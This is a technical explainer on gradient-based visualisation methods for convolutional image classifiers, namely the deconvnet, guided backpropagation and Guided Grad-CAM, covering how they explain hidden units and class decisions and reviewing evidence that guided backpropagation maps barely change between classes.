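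This is good evidence that the pictures were useful, since they suggested a change and the changed network performed better, but it is weaker evidence that a picture explains its own neuron. The first-layer fault was visible in the filters, which can be displayed as small images without a deconvnet. The aliasing affected the whole second layer, so finding it did not require each picture to be specific to one unit. The modified network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5 than AlexNet, which may account for part of the improvement.

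### Covering the highlighted region

The grey-square experiment described earlier was a more direct check. When the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture, the activity of the strongest layer-5 feature map dropped sharply. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the picture "genuinely corresponds" to the structure that stimulates the map, and that this validated their other pictures.

The experiment supports the location of the highlighted region, because covering pixels and running the network again measures the map's response without relying on the backward pass. But a square hides everything beneath it, so the test can't show whether the map depended on the particular edges in the picture or on something else in the same area, such as its colour. The square also adds edges of its own.

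Another weakness is that Zeiler and Fergus tested only the strongest map in each photograph. This map is likely to respond to something prominent, so a method that outlined prominent things regardless of the chosen unit could also pass the test. In the photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and the network then predicted "tennis ball" because the photograph also contained a ball. The map and the decision depended on the same region, so the result can't show whether the visualization was specific to the map.

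The photograph with the faces and the dog is more informative. Its strongest map picked out the faces while the classifier depended on the dog, so the deconvnet did not simply outline the object that determined the class. A stronger test would have also projected a map from the same photograph that responded to the dog, and checked whether the resulting picture showed the dog instead of the faces.

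The most active feature map may thus be the wrong one to explain when an analyst wants to understand a decision. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) instead calculates how much each hidden unit contributes to an output such as the highest logit. Its standard method is Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs so that the contributions add up to the output. Adding the contributions within a channel gives the channel's net effect on the prediction. In ResNet-50 and other convolutional networks, the contributions were concentrated in fewer positions than the activations were.

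Pictures that explain hidden units are hard to check because the units have no class labels. *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox from 2020, offers three views of any unit: the image that activates it most, a saliency map of that image and a synthetic image. The published demonstration uses the output units for ostrich, peacock and flamingo because a viewer can easily check those. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also notes that the exact selectivity of the hidden units it studies is not known beforehand. A method's success on output units therefore gives only indirect support for its pictures of hidden units.

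### Guided backpropagation on hidden units

Springenberg and colleagues followed the same procedure with guided backpropagation. For filters in the sixth and ninth layers of their network, they took the ten ImageNet patches that activated each filter most and showed the resulting pictures in a row. They did not print the pictures to scale, so readers can't see that a ninth-layer unit covers an area almost twice as wide as a sixth-layer unit does. They intended the rows to show the patterns these layers had learned, but gave no numerical measure of how well each row described its filter.

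In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a generative adversarial network on just over 3 million photographs of bedrooms, without class labels. Such a network consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. To find out whether the discriminator had learned about the contents of a bedroom, they used guided backpropagation to visualise the strongest responses of the first six features in its last convolutional layer. A "significant minority" of the features responded to beds, and Radford and colleagues also mention windows. Pictures made with random filters showed little recognisable structure.

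Taking the first six features avoids suspicion of cherry-picking, and the comparison with random filters makes the result more convincing than the trained pictures alone. But random filters change both the search for the strongest responses and the backward pass, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the beds visible. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs for both networks. The bed is also the central object in these photographs, so a method that highlighted the most prominent object would often show beds too.

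The discriminator also uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. The original rule for guided backpropagation doesn't cover this case. Where the input was negative, one could block the signal entirely, or multiply it by 0.2 and remove it only if it is negative. Radford and colleagues describe the experiment without specifying which they did.

Some later applications used only one image. *An Interpretation Architecture for Deep Learning Models*, a 2021 paper on diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images, applies guided backpropagation to one image of an infected patient and shows the results for eight randomly selected neurons in each layer of a modified AlexNet. It describes each result as the part of the image that most strongly activates the neuron. Even if this is correct, one image can't show what a neuron responds to in general, and a randomly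 selected neuron may barely respond to that image.

*Leveraging Guided Backpropagation to Select Convolutional Neural Networks for Plant Classification* (2022) compares intermediate layers of several networks on one photograph of barnyard grass. It interprets grey areas as features that do not contribute to the prediction. This is too strong, because the backward ReLU can also blank out pixels that do affect the output. A picture that starts from an intermediate layer also leaves out the layers above it, so it can't show which features contributed to the prediction.

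### One unit, a channel or a direction

The Captum library applies both methods to hidden neurons through the functions `NeuronGuidedBackprop` and `NeuronDeconvolution`, documented on its *Neuron Attribution* page. Each function takes a model, a layer and a selector for the neuron. The code for `NeuronDeconvolution` replaces the gradient of the output with the gradient of the selected neuron, then calls the same routine that explains a class score. The selector can also be a range of units or a function that combines several units into one number, so the user has to decide what counts as the neuron.

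The most specific choice is a single unit, which is one filter at one position. This suits the question of what in a particular patch caused the response. Selecting a whole channel is better suited to finding what excited the filter anywhere in the photograph. When a range of units is selected, Captum explains their sum, which, according to its documentation, is different from explaining each unit independently.

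The difference matters for guided backpropagation because its maps do not add up as plain gradients do, so a map of the whole channel can omit a pattern that a map of one of its units shows. Suppose two units in a channel, $u$ and $v$, both receive input from an active unit $h$ in the layer below, with weights $+2$ and $-3$. Starting from $u$ sends a signal of 2 through $h$, and starting from $v$ sends nothing through $h$, because the backward ReLU removes the $-3$. The sum of the two maps therefore includes the pattern that excites $h$. Starting from $u + v$ gives $2 - 3 = -1$ at $h$, which the backward ReLU also removes, so the combined map omits that pattern.

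The third option is a direction in activation space. Let $a_k$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at some position and $d_k$ a weight that the analyst gives to it. The quantity to explain is

$$t = \sum_k d_k a_k$$

and the starting signal is the list of weights $d$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Analysts use directions because a concept that people recognise need not correspond to one unit. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes this as the typical situation in convolutional networks, where evidence is spread over many channels and layers. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) adds that two concepts of opposite sign can share one feature map.

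Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations in one layer of their generator whether a position lay on a window. The regression's weights, which define a direction, were positive for 200 feature maps. When Radford and colleagues removed all 200, the generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. Some of these maps may not have mattered, but a picture of any single one would probably have been a poor explanation of how the generator drew windows.

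The deconvnet and guided backpropagation can't show the effect of a direction's negative weights when the layer ends in a ReLU. For example, the direction $d = (1, -1)$ adds one feature map and subtracts another. The plain gradient carries both signals down, but the backward ReLU in the other two methods removes the $-1$, so their pictures are the same as for the first feature map alone, $d = (1, 0)$.

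### Hidden features in recent work

A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, still presents the deconvnet as a way to see what a layer or neuron is "looking for". The survey's formula for the deconvnet alternates unpooling and transposed convolution but omits the backward ReLU.

Several newer methods explain features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature is meant to capture one concept that the original units mix with others. *SALVE* (2025) explains these features with Grad-FAM, which adapts Grad-CAM, a method for explaining class scores. Grad-FAM replaces the class score with the chosen feature's activation, uses the gradient to weight each feature map by its importance for that activation, and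 combines the maps into a heatmap. Like Zeiler and Fergus's method, it explains a hidden activation, but its backward signal stops at a convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

Other work locates features without a backward pass. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows the patches that activate a sparse feature most and masks the regions where it is inactive. *Resolving superposition* enlarges 64 by 64 activation maps to the input's 128 by 128 pixels and lays them over the image. These overlays show where a feature was active, but not which details in that area caused the activity. The deconvnet was supposed to identify those details.

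*From Activation to Intervention* addresses this gap by changing the feature's activation. One of its formats shows each photograph and its overlay alongside two reconstructions of the image, one with the activation reduced and one with it increased. The viewer looks for the property that changes consistently between them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for altered images that keep a unit's activation at the same level, to find which changes the unit tolerates. Zeiler and Fergus had tried to infer this tolerance from the differences between nine photographs.

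## How are they used to explain a decision, and why is that the commoner use?

To explain a decision, an analyst sets the starting signal to 1 at the logit of one class and 0 at every other logit, then runs the backward pass down to the pixels. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a hidden neuron, with the same filters, switches and ReLU rules. Explaining a decision also takes less work. The analyst doesn't have to search for images that excite the unit, because they already have the photograph whose classification needs explaining, and they don't have to crop it, because a logit depends on the whole photograph.

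The deconvnet originally started from the unit's own activation instead of a 1. This is harmless for a hidden ReLU unit, whose activation is never negative, but a logit can be negative. Starting from a logit of −2 would reverse the sign of every signal, so the first backward ReLU would remove the evidence for the class and keep the evidence against it.

The map can be made for a class other than the one the network predicted. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), such a map can help to analyse why the network gave a particular answer. For a misclassified photograph, one might make a map for the predicted class and another for the correct class. Both backward passes use the same forward masks and switches, so any difference between the two maps must come from the starting signal.

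At the end of the pass, each pixel has three values, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, so a pixel with the values 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.7. Averaging would give about −0.03 and make the pixel almost invisible. The absolute value hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score, but it still seems to be the better choice in practice, because *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on it.

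### Why start at the logit and not the probability?

The network's final output is a probability, so starting one step earlier needs a reason. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what changes. If $z_i$ are the logits and $y_i$ the probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i} = y_c(\delta_{ic} - y_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Starting from the probability of class $c$ is therefore the same as starting from all the logits at once, with a positive signal at $c$ and negative signals at its rivals.

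Suppose the logits are 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for car. The probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the starting signal for the probability of "dog" is about 0.20, −0.19 and −0.01. If a patch of fur raises the dog and cat logits equally, its effects on the probability almost cancel, but the map for the dog logit would show the fur at full strength.

The choice also affects which signals guided backpropagation removes. There is no ReLU at the logits, so the signals from different classes add up in the layer below before the first backward ReLU acts. For example, an active hidden unit might have a weight of 2 to "dog" and 3 to "cat". Backpropagating from the dog logit gives the unit a signal of 2, which passes. Backpropagating from the dog probability gives it about −0.17, which the backward ReLU removes. The logit map can therefore include features that support a rival class more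 strongly than the chosen one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) raises the same objection to logits, although it notes that most methods use them.

The usual argument for explaining the logit rather than the probability is that the logit concentrates on one class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried synthesising images by maximising the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent". Explaining the probability can also produce very small gradients. At a probability of 0.999, the starting signal at the chosen logit is only about 0.001, and Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods in which such vanishing gradients cause trouble. In a single guided backpropagation map, however, a weak starting signal affects only the brightness, which rescaling can correct unless the computer rounds the signal to zero. The backdoor benchmark adds some empirical support for logits,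 since gradient-based methods located the relevant pixels better when they explained logits.

Lerma and Lucas themselves generally favour probabilities, because logits are partly arbitrary. Adding the same quantity $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if $t$ depends on the image, it changes every logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding a term that depends on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities, and heatmaps based on them stayed the same, but the logit-based heatmaps were badly distorted. The demonstration used Grad-CAM, a method described below, but a guided backpropagation map of a logit would also be affected by the added term.

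A logit map explains the score of one class, but the decision depends on how that score compares with the others. The backward pass usually starts from a single logit. To explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat", one could instead start with 1 at the dog logit and −1 at the cat logit.

### Guided Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wrote that a good explanation of a class should locate that class in the image and show fine detail. Guided backpropagation provided the detail, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. They therefore multiplied its map by a coarser one that depended on the class.

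The coarse map comes from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It starts from the class logit $y^c$ and carries the plain gradient down only as far as the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ in that layer, it averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions, which gives the map a weight for the chosen class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k,\; 0\Big)$$

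The result $L^c$ is a heatmap that is bright where feature maps that support the class are active. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the heatmap has 14 by 14 values, each covering a block of 16 by 16 pixels. That is enough detail to locate the cat, but Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the heatmap doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph by interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Suppose the guided map has a value of 0.8 on both the cat's stripes and the dog's ear, and the cat heatmap has a value of 0.9 on the cat and 0 on the dog. The product is 0.72 on the stripes and 0 on the ear. Using the dog heatmap instead keeps the ear and removes the stripes. Replacing guided backpropagation with the deconvnet gave similar results, but with more artefacts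 and noise.

Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted the stripes in the product as important for predicting that variety of cat, but the way the product is constructed doesn't justify this. If the guided map is almost the same for both classes, nearly all the information about the class comes from the heatmap, which is too coarse to show individual stripes. The stripes appear because guided backpropagation produces them for any chosen class. The product has the same weakness, which later contributed to its failure in randomisation tests.

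Guided Grad-CAM helped people tell which class a visualisation depicted. Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs with exactly two labelled categories and asked 43 online workers which of the two each visualisation showed. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second study, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So the workers could identify the better network from the pictures, but guided backpropagation produced most of this effect without the class-specific heatmap.

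Selvaraju and colleagues also used the product to examine VGG-16's mistakes, comparing the map for the wrong prediction with the map for the correct class. They judged from examples that some seemingly absurd predictions had reasonable explanations, such as ambiguous ImageNet categories.

The most thoroughly checked application in the Grad-CAM paper used Grad-CAM alone. The researchers trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and the heatmaps suggested that the model relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the set without enlarging it, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement supports the diagnosis in a way that another convincing picture could not, but it does not test the fine detail that guided backpropagation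 adds.

Guided Grad-CAM is still used, particularly in medicine, where Grad-CAM is common. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), on medical image attribution, presents guided backpropagation as the way to deal with Grad-CAM's low resolution.

### Which way up is a photograph?

In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) trained a network to classify photographs as rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They replaced the 1,000 outputs of VGG-16 with four and continued training from its ImageNet weights. The network classified 98.5% of the photographs correctly on SUN-397, a standard collection of scenes, compared with 92.4% for the best earlier method. On their own harder collection of about 250,000 Flickr photographs, it classified 92.5% correctly.

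To find out which cues the network used, they ran guided backpropagation from the largest of the four outputs for each photograph. They preferred it to the plain gradient because the backward ReLU hides pixels that support an answer only by suppressing a feature that counts against it. They considered such evidence less useful to display, since an image lacks far more features than it contains. This is a reasonable choice for finding visible cues, as long as the viewer knows that the map omits some of the evidence behind the output.

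In a correctly oriented indoor photograph, the map outlined a light fixture, which usually hangs from the ceiling. The network judged another photograph to be upright when it needed turning by 180 degrees. The map for that photograph outlined a wine glass, which Joshi and Guerzhoy suggest the network mistook for a light fixture. Other maps showed birds and people in photographs the network had oriented correctly, and a rooster in one it had oriented incorrectly.

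Joshi and Guerzhoy call these interpretations "necessarily speculative" and report no quantitative check. The wine-glass explanation is plausible, but a glass has strong outlines and might stand out in the map for any of the four orientations. They could easily have tested this by running the backward pass from the other three outputs. They could also have covered the glass to see whether the network changed its answer. The maps alone don't support their conclusion that the network detects objects in order to orient photographs. They also cite the finding that training worked best when it began from object-recognition weights, but such weights might help for other reasons, such as better edge and texture filters.

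### Finding an extra pathway in the heart

In a healthy heart, the electrical signal for each beat travels from the upper to the lower chambers through the atrioventricular node. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have at least one extra connection, an accessory pathway, which can cause a dangerously fast heartbeat. Doctors treat the condition by destroying the pathway with a catheter, so they need to know its location beforehand.

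In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues trained a network to assign the accessory pathway to one of 24 regions of the heart. The input was an electrocardiogram (ECG) with 12 leads, each recording the voltage from a different angle. They used 8,842 simulated ECGs from a computer model of one healthy person's heart. Earlier researchers had placed accessory pathways at many positions in the model.

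Ragonesi and colleagues treated each ECG as an image 200 time steps high and 12 leads wide. A network that took this image as input identified the correct region in 95.03% of test cases. Another version, which took the leads as separate input channels, was slightly more accurate at 95.48%. However, its last feature maps had only one value per time step, so Grad-CAM couldn't distinguish the leads. They therefore explained the image version.

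They made maps from the logit of the correct region, using guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and their product. All three highlighted the QRS complex, the large spike produced when the lower chambers activate, and the delta wave, which is a slurred start to that spike and is typical of the syndrome. Grad-CAM highlighted broad stretches across many leads, guided backpropagation picked out particular leads, and the product was the most localised. The image version of the network never shrank its feature maps, so Grad-CAM already had a value for every time step and lead. The product therefore narrowed a map that was broad despite its full resolution, whereas in VGG-16 it made up for a coarse grid.

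Ragonesi and colleagues then calculated each lead's importance. For each region, they summed the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM maps in each lead, over all correctly classified test ECGs, and divided by the total for all 12 leads. Lead V2 ranked highest, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL, and lead I ranked lowest.

Ragonesi and colleagues checked the results in two ways. The expert who had generated the ECGs compared the segments highlighted in the maps with the spread of activation in the heart model. The researchers also compared the ranking with an earlier study of the same simulated ECGs, which had found that the position of the pathway affected V2 most. They took the agreement as a sign that the network relied on real properties of the heart instead of spurious correlations.

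The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both analyses used data from the same simulated heart. If V2 varies most in the data, a method that highlights conspicuous variation could rank it first even if the network relied on other leads. A direct test would be to blank out V2, measure how much accuracy falls, and then do the same for lead I. Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that V2's prominence may partly reflect the heart's orientation and the electrode placement, and they plan to test the network on real patients.

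They also explained only correct classifications. The network misclassified 44 test ECGs but gave the true region the second-highest probability in 39 of them. Maps for the predicted and true regions could have shown whether the method helps when a doctor would most need an explanation.

### Are decisions really the commoner target?

None of the surveys considered here counts how often researchers have used these methods to explain decisions versus hidden neurons. The claim that explaining decisions is more common is therefore based on the survey authors' judgement and on how they define the field.

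In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) review over 300 works on interpreting the inside of neural networks. They write that much research uses gradient-based attribution to study the features that influence "neural responses or model outputs", and that most of it concerns attributions on inputs. This doesn't mean that most of it explains decisions, because a deconvnet picture of a hidden neuron also assigns credit to input pixels rather than to internal neurons. Their review also excludes input attribution, so it can't settle how common each use is.

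Surveys of explanation methods give better support. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) places guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods for explaining individual classification decisions. Ayyar and colleagues define the whole problem as scoring pixels by their contribution to a class score. They introduce the deconvnet as a mapping from the class score to the pixels, although Zeiler and Fergus had used it for hidden feature maps. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) makes the strongest claim about frequency, calling the gradient of an output unit the most commonly used method for interpreting deep networks. But it means the plain gradient, and it gives no figures for the claim.

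Earlier descriptions suggest that explaining neurons was once the more common use. *VisualBackProp* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as showing the part of an image that most activates a given neuron. Joshi and Guerzhoy write that researchers had "mostly" used such methods to visualise particular neurons, and they present their own use for decisions as less usual. They published the paper at a conference in 2017 and posted it on a preprint server in 2023, so the remark describes the methods' first few years. Most likely, the methods began as tools for neurons and their main use later shifted to decisions. A count of published applications could confirm this, but surveys about explaining predictions would be a biased sample because they mostly cover that use.

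### Why the use may have shifted

The demand for explanations of decisions is well documented. Ayyar and colleagues motivate their survey with a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Ragonesi and colleagues consider the lack of transparency a barrier to clinical use, and a doctor deciding where to place a catheter needs to know about the predicted region, not about one of the network's hidden units. Räuker and colleagues mention accountability for misuse and failures, and say that seeing how systems fail could help regulators set rules. These demands may well have caused the shift, but that is an inference.

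Decisions are also more convenient to study. Each class logit has a name from the training labels, and existing data can be used to score an explanation of it. Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. None of their five guesses was right for 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which unlike their method was trained on more than class labels, failed on 29.9%. Nobody has a comparable set of correct boxes for an arbitrary hidden unit. This convenience may have steered researchers towards decisions, but that is again an inference, since the papers report the scores without giving this as a reason for their choice of target.

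Hidden units have other disadvantages besides the search for suitable images. Räuker and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and warn that interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. Other neurons are "frivolous", meaning that removing them has little effect on the network. An analyst who picks a hidden unit may therefore explain only part of what it does, or explain something that hardly matters. A class logit can also respond to several unrelated patterns, but it always matters to the decision.

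Someone who wants to understand a neuron has good alternatives to guided backpropagation. Räuker and colleagues list searching for the images that activate it most, synthesising images, and ablation, which means switching the neuron off and observing how the network's behaviour changes. They cite a study in which real images that strongly activated a neuron helped people predict its responses better than synthesised ones did. These methods are less able to replace guided backpropagation for explaining decisions. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that synthesising images by activation maximisation is poorly suited to explaining individual predictions, because the result doesn't correspond to any particular photograph.

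Grad-CAM is a strong competitor to guided backpropagation for explaining decisions, but it may also have helped to keep guided backpropagation in use. Selvaraju and colleagues said that Grad-CAM could visualise any activation in a network, but they chose to concentrate on decisions. In Guided Grad-CAM, they added its heatmap to guided backpropagation, which could not distinguish the classes by itself. Anyone who adopted Guided Grad-CAM for its sharper pictures therefore also computed a guided backpropagation map of a class score. This may explain some of guided backpropagation's popularity for decisions, but no source records how many users came to it this way.

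## Does the picture change when another neuron or class is chosen?

If a photograph of a dog on a lawn activates one hidden unit that responds to fur and another that responds to grass, the pictures explaining the two units should look different. If the pictures are the same, they can't show what distinguishes the units, however closely they match the photograph. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that a faithful method should give different explanations for different decisions. They treat this only as a necessary condition. A method that drew new random noise for each class would also meet it.

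Similar pictures may be correct for some pairs of units. For example, the logits of two dog breeds could both depend on the dog's head. A good test therefore compares units whose pictures should differ.

For a network with fixed weights, the map $M$ depends on two inputs:

$$M = B(e, r)$$

Here $B$ is the backward pass, $e$ is the starting signal and $r$ is the information stored during the forward pass. This information consists of the switches and, except in the deconvnet, the forward masks. The starting signal specifies the unit directly. The stored information comes from the photograph and is the same for every unit in a layer.

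When an analyst explains a hidden neuron, however, the stored information also depends indirectly on the neuron because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, the analyst has first searched a large collection for a photograph that excites it. The resulting picture may suit the neuron because the backward pass singled out what the neuron responded to, or only because the search found a fitting photograph, which the backward pass would have reproduced from any starting signal. To tell which, the analyst has to keep the same photograph and choose a different neuron.

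### Same photograph, different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this with AlexNet and a photograph of a house. They kept the masks and switches from one forward pass and ran the backward pass from three starting signals. The first had a 1 at the most active unit, the second had a 1 at another unit picked at random from those that gave a non-blank picture, and the third had random non-negative values at all units. They did this for both the last pooling layer (pool5) and the logits (fc8), using the deconvnet, the plain gradient and DeSaliNet, their close equivalent of guided backpropagation.

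The pictures barely differed for any of the three methods, and differed least at the logits. The mixture is the most troubling case because it corresponds to no neuron or class in the network, yet its picture looked like an explanation of one. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the stored information largely determines the result and that these methods give "poor direct characterizations of neurons", especially deep ones.

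The pictures from pool5 covered a smaller area than those from fc8, but this is because the architecture gives pool5 neurons smaller receptive fields. Even within the receptive field, the picture fades towards the sides. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the values of one such picture to the power 0.1, which turns a value of 0.001 into about 0.5, and the faint outer parts became visible. They attribute the fading to the architecture too. The bright centre of a neuron's picture may therefore be an effect common to every neuron in the layer, rather than a sign of what that particular neuron responded to.

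Mahendran and Vedaldi compared these pictures by eye, without measuring their similarity, and tested only deep layers. In the first convolutional layer, units with different filters must give different pictures, because the backward pass from a unit there draws the unit's own filter. The methods must therefore lose their selectivity somewhere between the first layer and pool5, but this experiment doesn't show where.

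Synthesising an image that maximises a unit's activity avoids the problem. The search starts from noise instead of a photograph chosen for the unit. Each change to the image also changes the masks and switches, so how they change over the search depends on the unit.

### How much the masks and switches reveal

The masks and switches can have this much influence because they contain a lot of information about the photograph. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstruction experiment, described earlier, the error was 46% lower with both masks and switches than with masks alone.

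That experiment measured how much information is available to a network trained to use it. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are not trained this way and may use less of it. But the result makes it plausible that a backward pass could reconstruct much of a photograph without information from the starting signal.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the stored information to phase in a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has the form

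$$A\cos(\omega x + \theta)$$

where the amplitude $A$ is the wave's strength and the phase $\theta$ fixes its position. Changing $\theta$ by $\Delta\theta$ shifts the wave by $\Delta\theta/\omega$, and changing it by $\pi$ swaps light and dark. If one replaces all the amplitudes of a photograph with random numbers but keeps the phases, the edges of the original objects remain recognisable.

In the backward pass, the switches preserve the positions of the activations, much as phase preserves the positions of waves. The backward ReLU keeps every signal non-negative, which prevents light and dark from swapping. Neither records how strong the activations were. On this analogy, a new starting signal acts like a new set of amplitudes, changing the strengths of the patterns but not the positions of the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that an image with random amplitudes looks rather like a deconvnet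 or DeSaliNet picture made from a random positive starting signal.

The analogy fits the plain gradient less well. The plain gradient has no backward ReLU, so a new starting signal can change the signal at a hidden unit from positive to negative, which corresponds to a phase change of $\pi$. The plain gradient should therefore be more selective than the other two methods.

### Measuring the change between classes

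Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that difference. They put a photograph of a tabby cat through a trained VGG-16 and started the backward pass from the highest logit, then from several randomly chosen ones. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, while the plain gradient changed greatly. Nie and colleagues explain the stability of the first two with a theory that both methods partly copy the input image. They got broadly similar results with other photographs and with ResNet-50.

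They then measured the change on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two logits at random, made a map for each and calculated the $\ell_2$ distance between the maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, guided backpropagation changed slightly less than the deconvnet did, although its pictures are cleaner.

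*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports the same ranking for VGG-19, based on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classes. It also shows that a large distance between maps can be misleading. Deep Taylor decomposition, another backward method, had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation, but inspection of the maps showed that it did not distinguish the classes. For some photographs, its two maps were identical. For others, one class had a negative logit and therefore a blank map, so the distance was large even though the method had located nothing specific to either class.

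Li and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, which a network is unlikely to recognise by the same features. A correlation of 1 means the two maps show the same pattern, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The average correlation over two collections of photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, was 0.99 for guided backpropagation, 0.461 for the plain gradient and 0.013 for Grad-CAM. In one example, the guided backpropagation maps for "cat", the highest-scoring class, and "bed", the lowest-scoring class, were almost identical.

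Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, made the same comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. They calculated maps at several layers as well as at the pixels, and guided backpropagation had a correlation close to 1 at all of them. Its lack of class sensitivity is therefore one of the better established facts about the method, since several research groups have found it using several networks and measures.

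Nie and colleagues also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, though it still looked like a panda. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the plain gradient is sensitive to class, because the alteration changed the ReLU masks as well as the predicted class, and either could have changed the map. But it makes the guided backpropagation result more striking, since that map stayed almost the same even though both the masks and the class had changed.

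### Does the plain gradient depend on the class?

Mahendran and Vedaldi found the plain gradient as insensitive as the other methods, and Rebuffi and colleagues, including Vedaldi, repeated that finding in 2020. Nie and colleagues found instead that the plain gradient is sensitive to the class. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among earlier researchers who observed this, but that is not what Mahendran and Vedaldi reported.

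Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, agree with Mahendran and Vedaldi. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units below, layer by layer. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, its maps were almost identical for the three most probable classes and for a random mixture of ten others. Gu and colleagues argue that the masks and switches determine which units can receive any signal, so the maps highlight the same pixels for every class. They extend this explanation to the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

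The conclusion does not follow for the plain gradient, because two maps can involve the same pixels and still differ. Suppose two pixels each feed their own active hidden unit with a weight of 1, the dog logit is $3h_1 + h_2$ and the cat logit is $h_1 + 3h_2$. The gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Both pixels are nonzero in both maps, but the first has the larger gradient for dog and the second has the larger gradient for cat. The form of LRP that Gu and colleagues tested passes relevance only through positive weights in every layer except the first, so its failure may have more in common with that of the backward ReLU.

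The choice of layer doesn't explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi disagree with Nie and colleagues. Both papers tested the logits, where Mahendran and Vedaldi found the least change. Both also compared the most active unit with random ones, but only Mahendran and Vedaldi added a weighted mixture of units. For the plain gradient, the map of a mixture of classes is the weighted sum of their individual maps, so a pattern that all the classes share adds up, while patterns specific to single classes tend to average out. If the mixture's map looks like the map of one class, the shared pattern probably dominates both. That pattern may have little to do with the decision, because it affects all the logits alike.

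Differences in how the maps were displayed could have contributed. Mahendran and Vedaldi rescaled each map by one of its own extreme values and passed it through a sigmoid, which compresses large values. Nie and colleagues also normalised their maps. Both procedures hide differences in overall strength, so a class with a very weak gradient can produce a picture as bright as any other.

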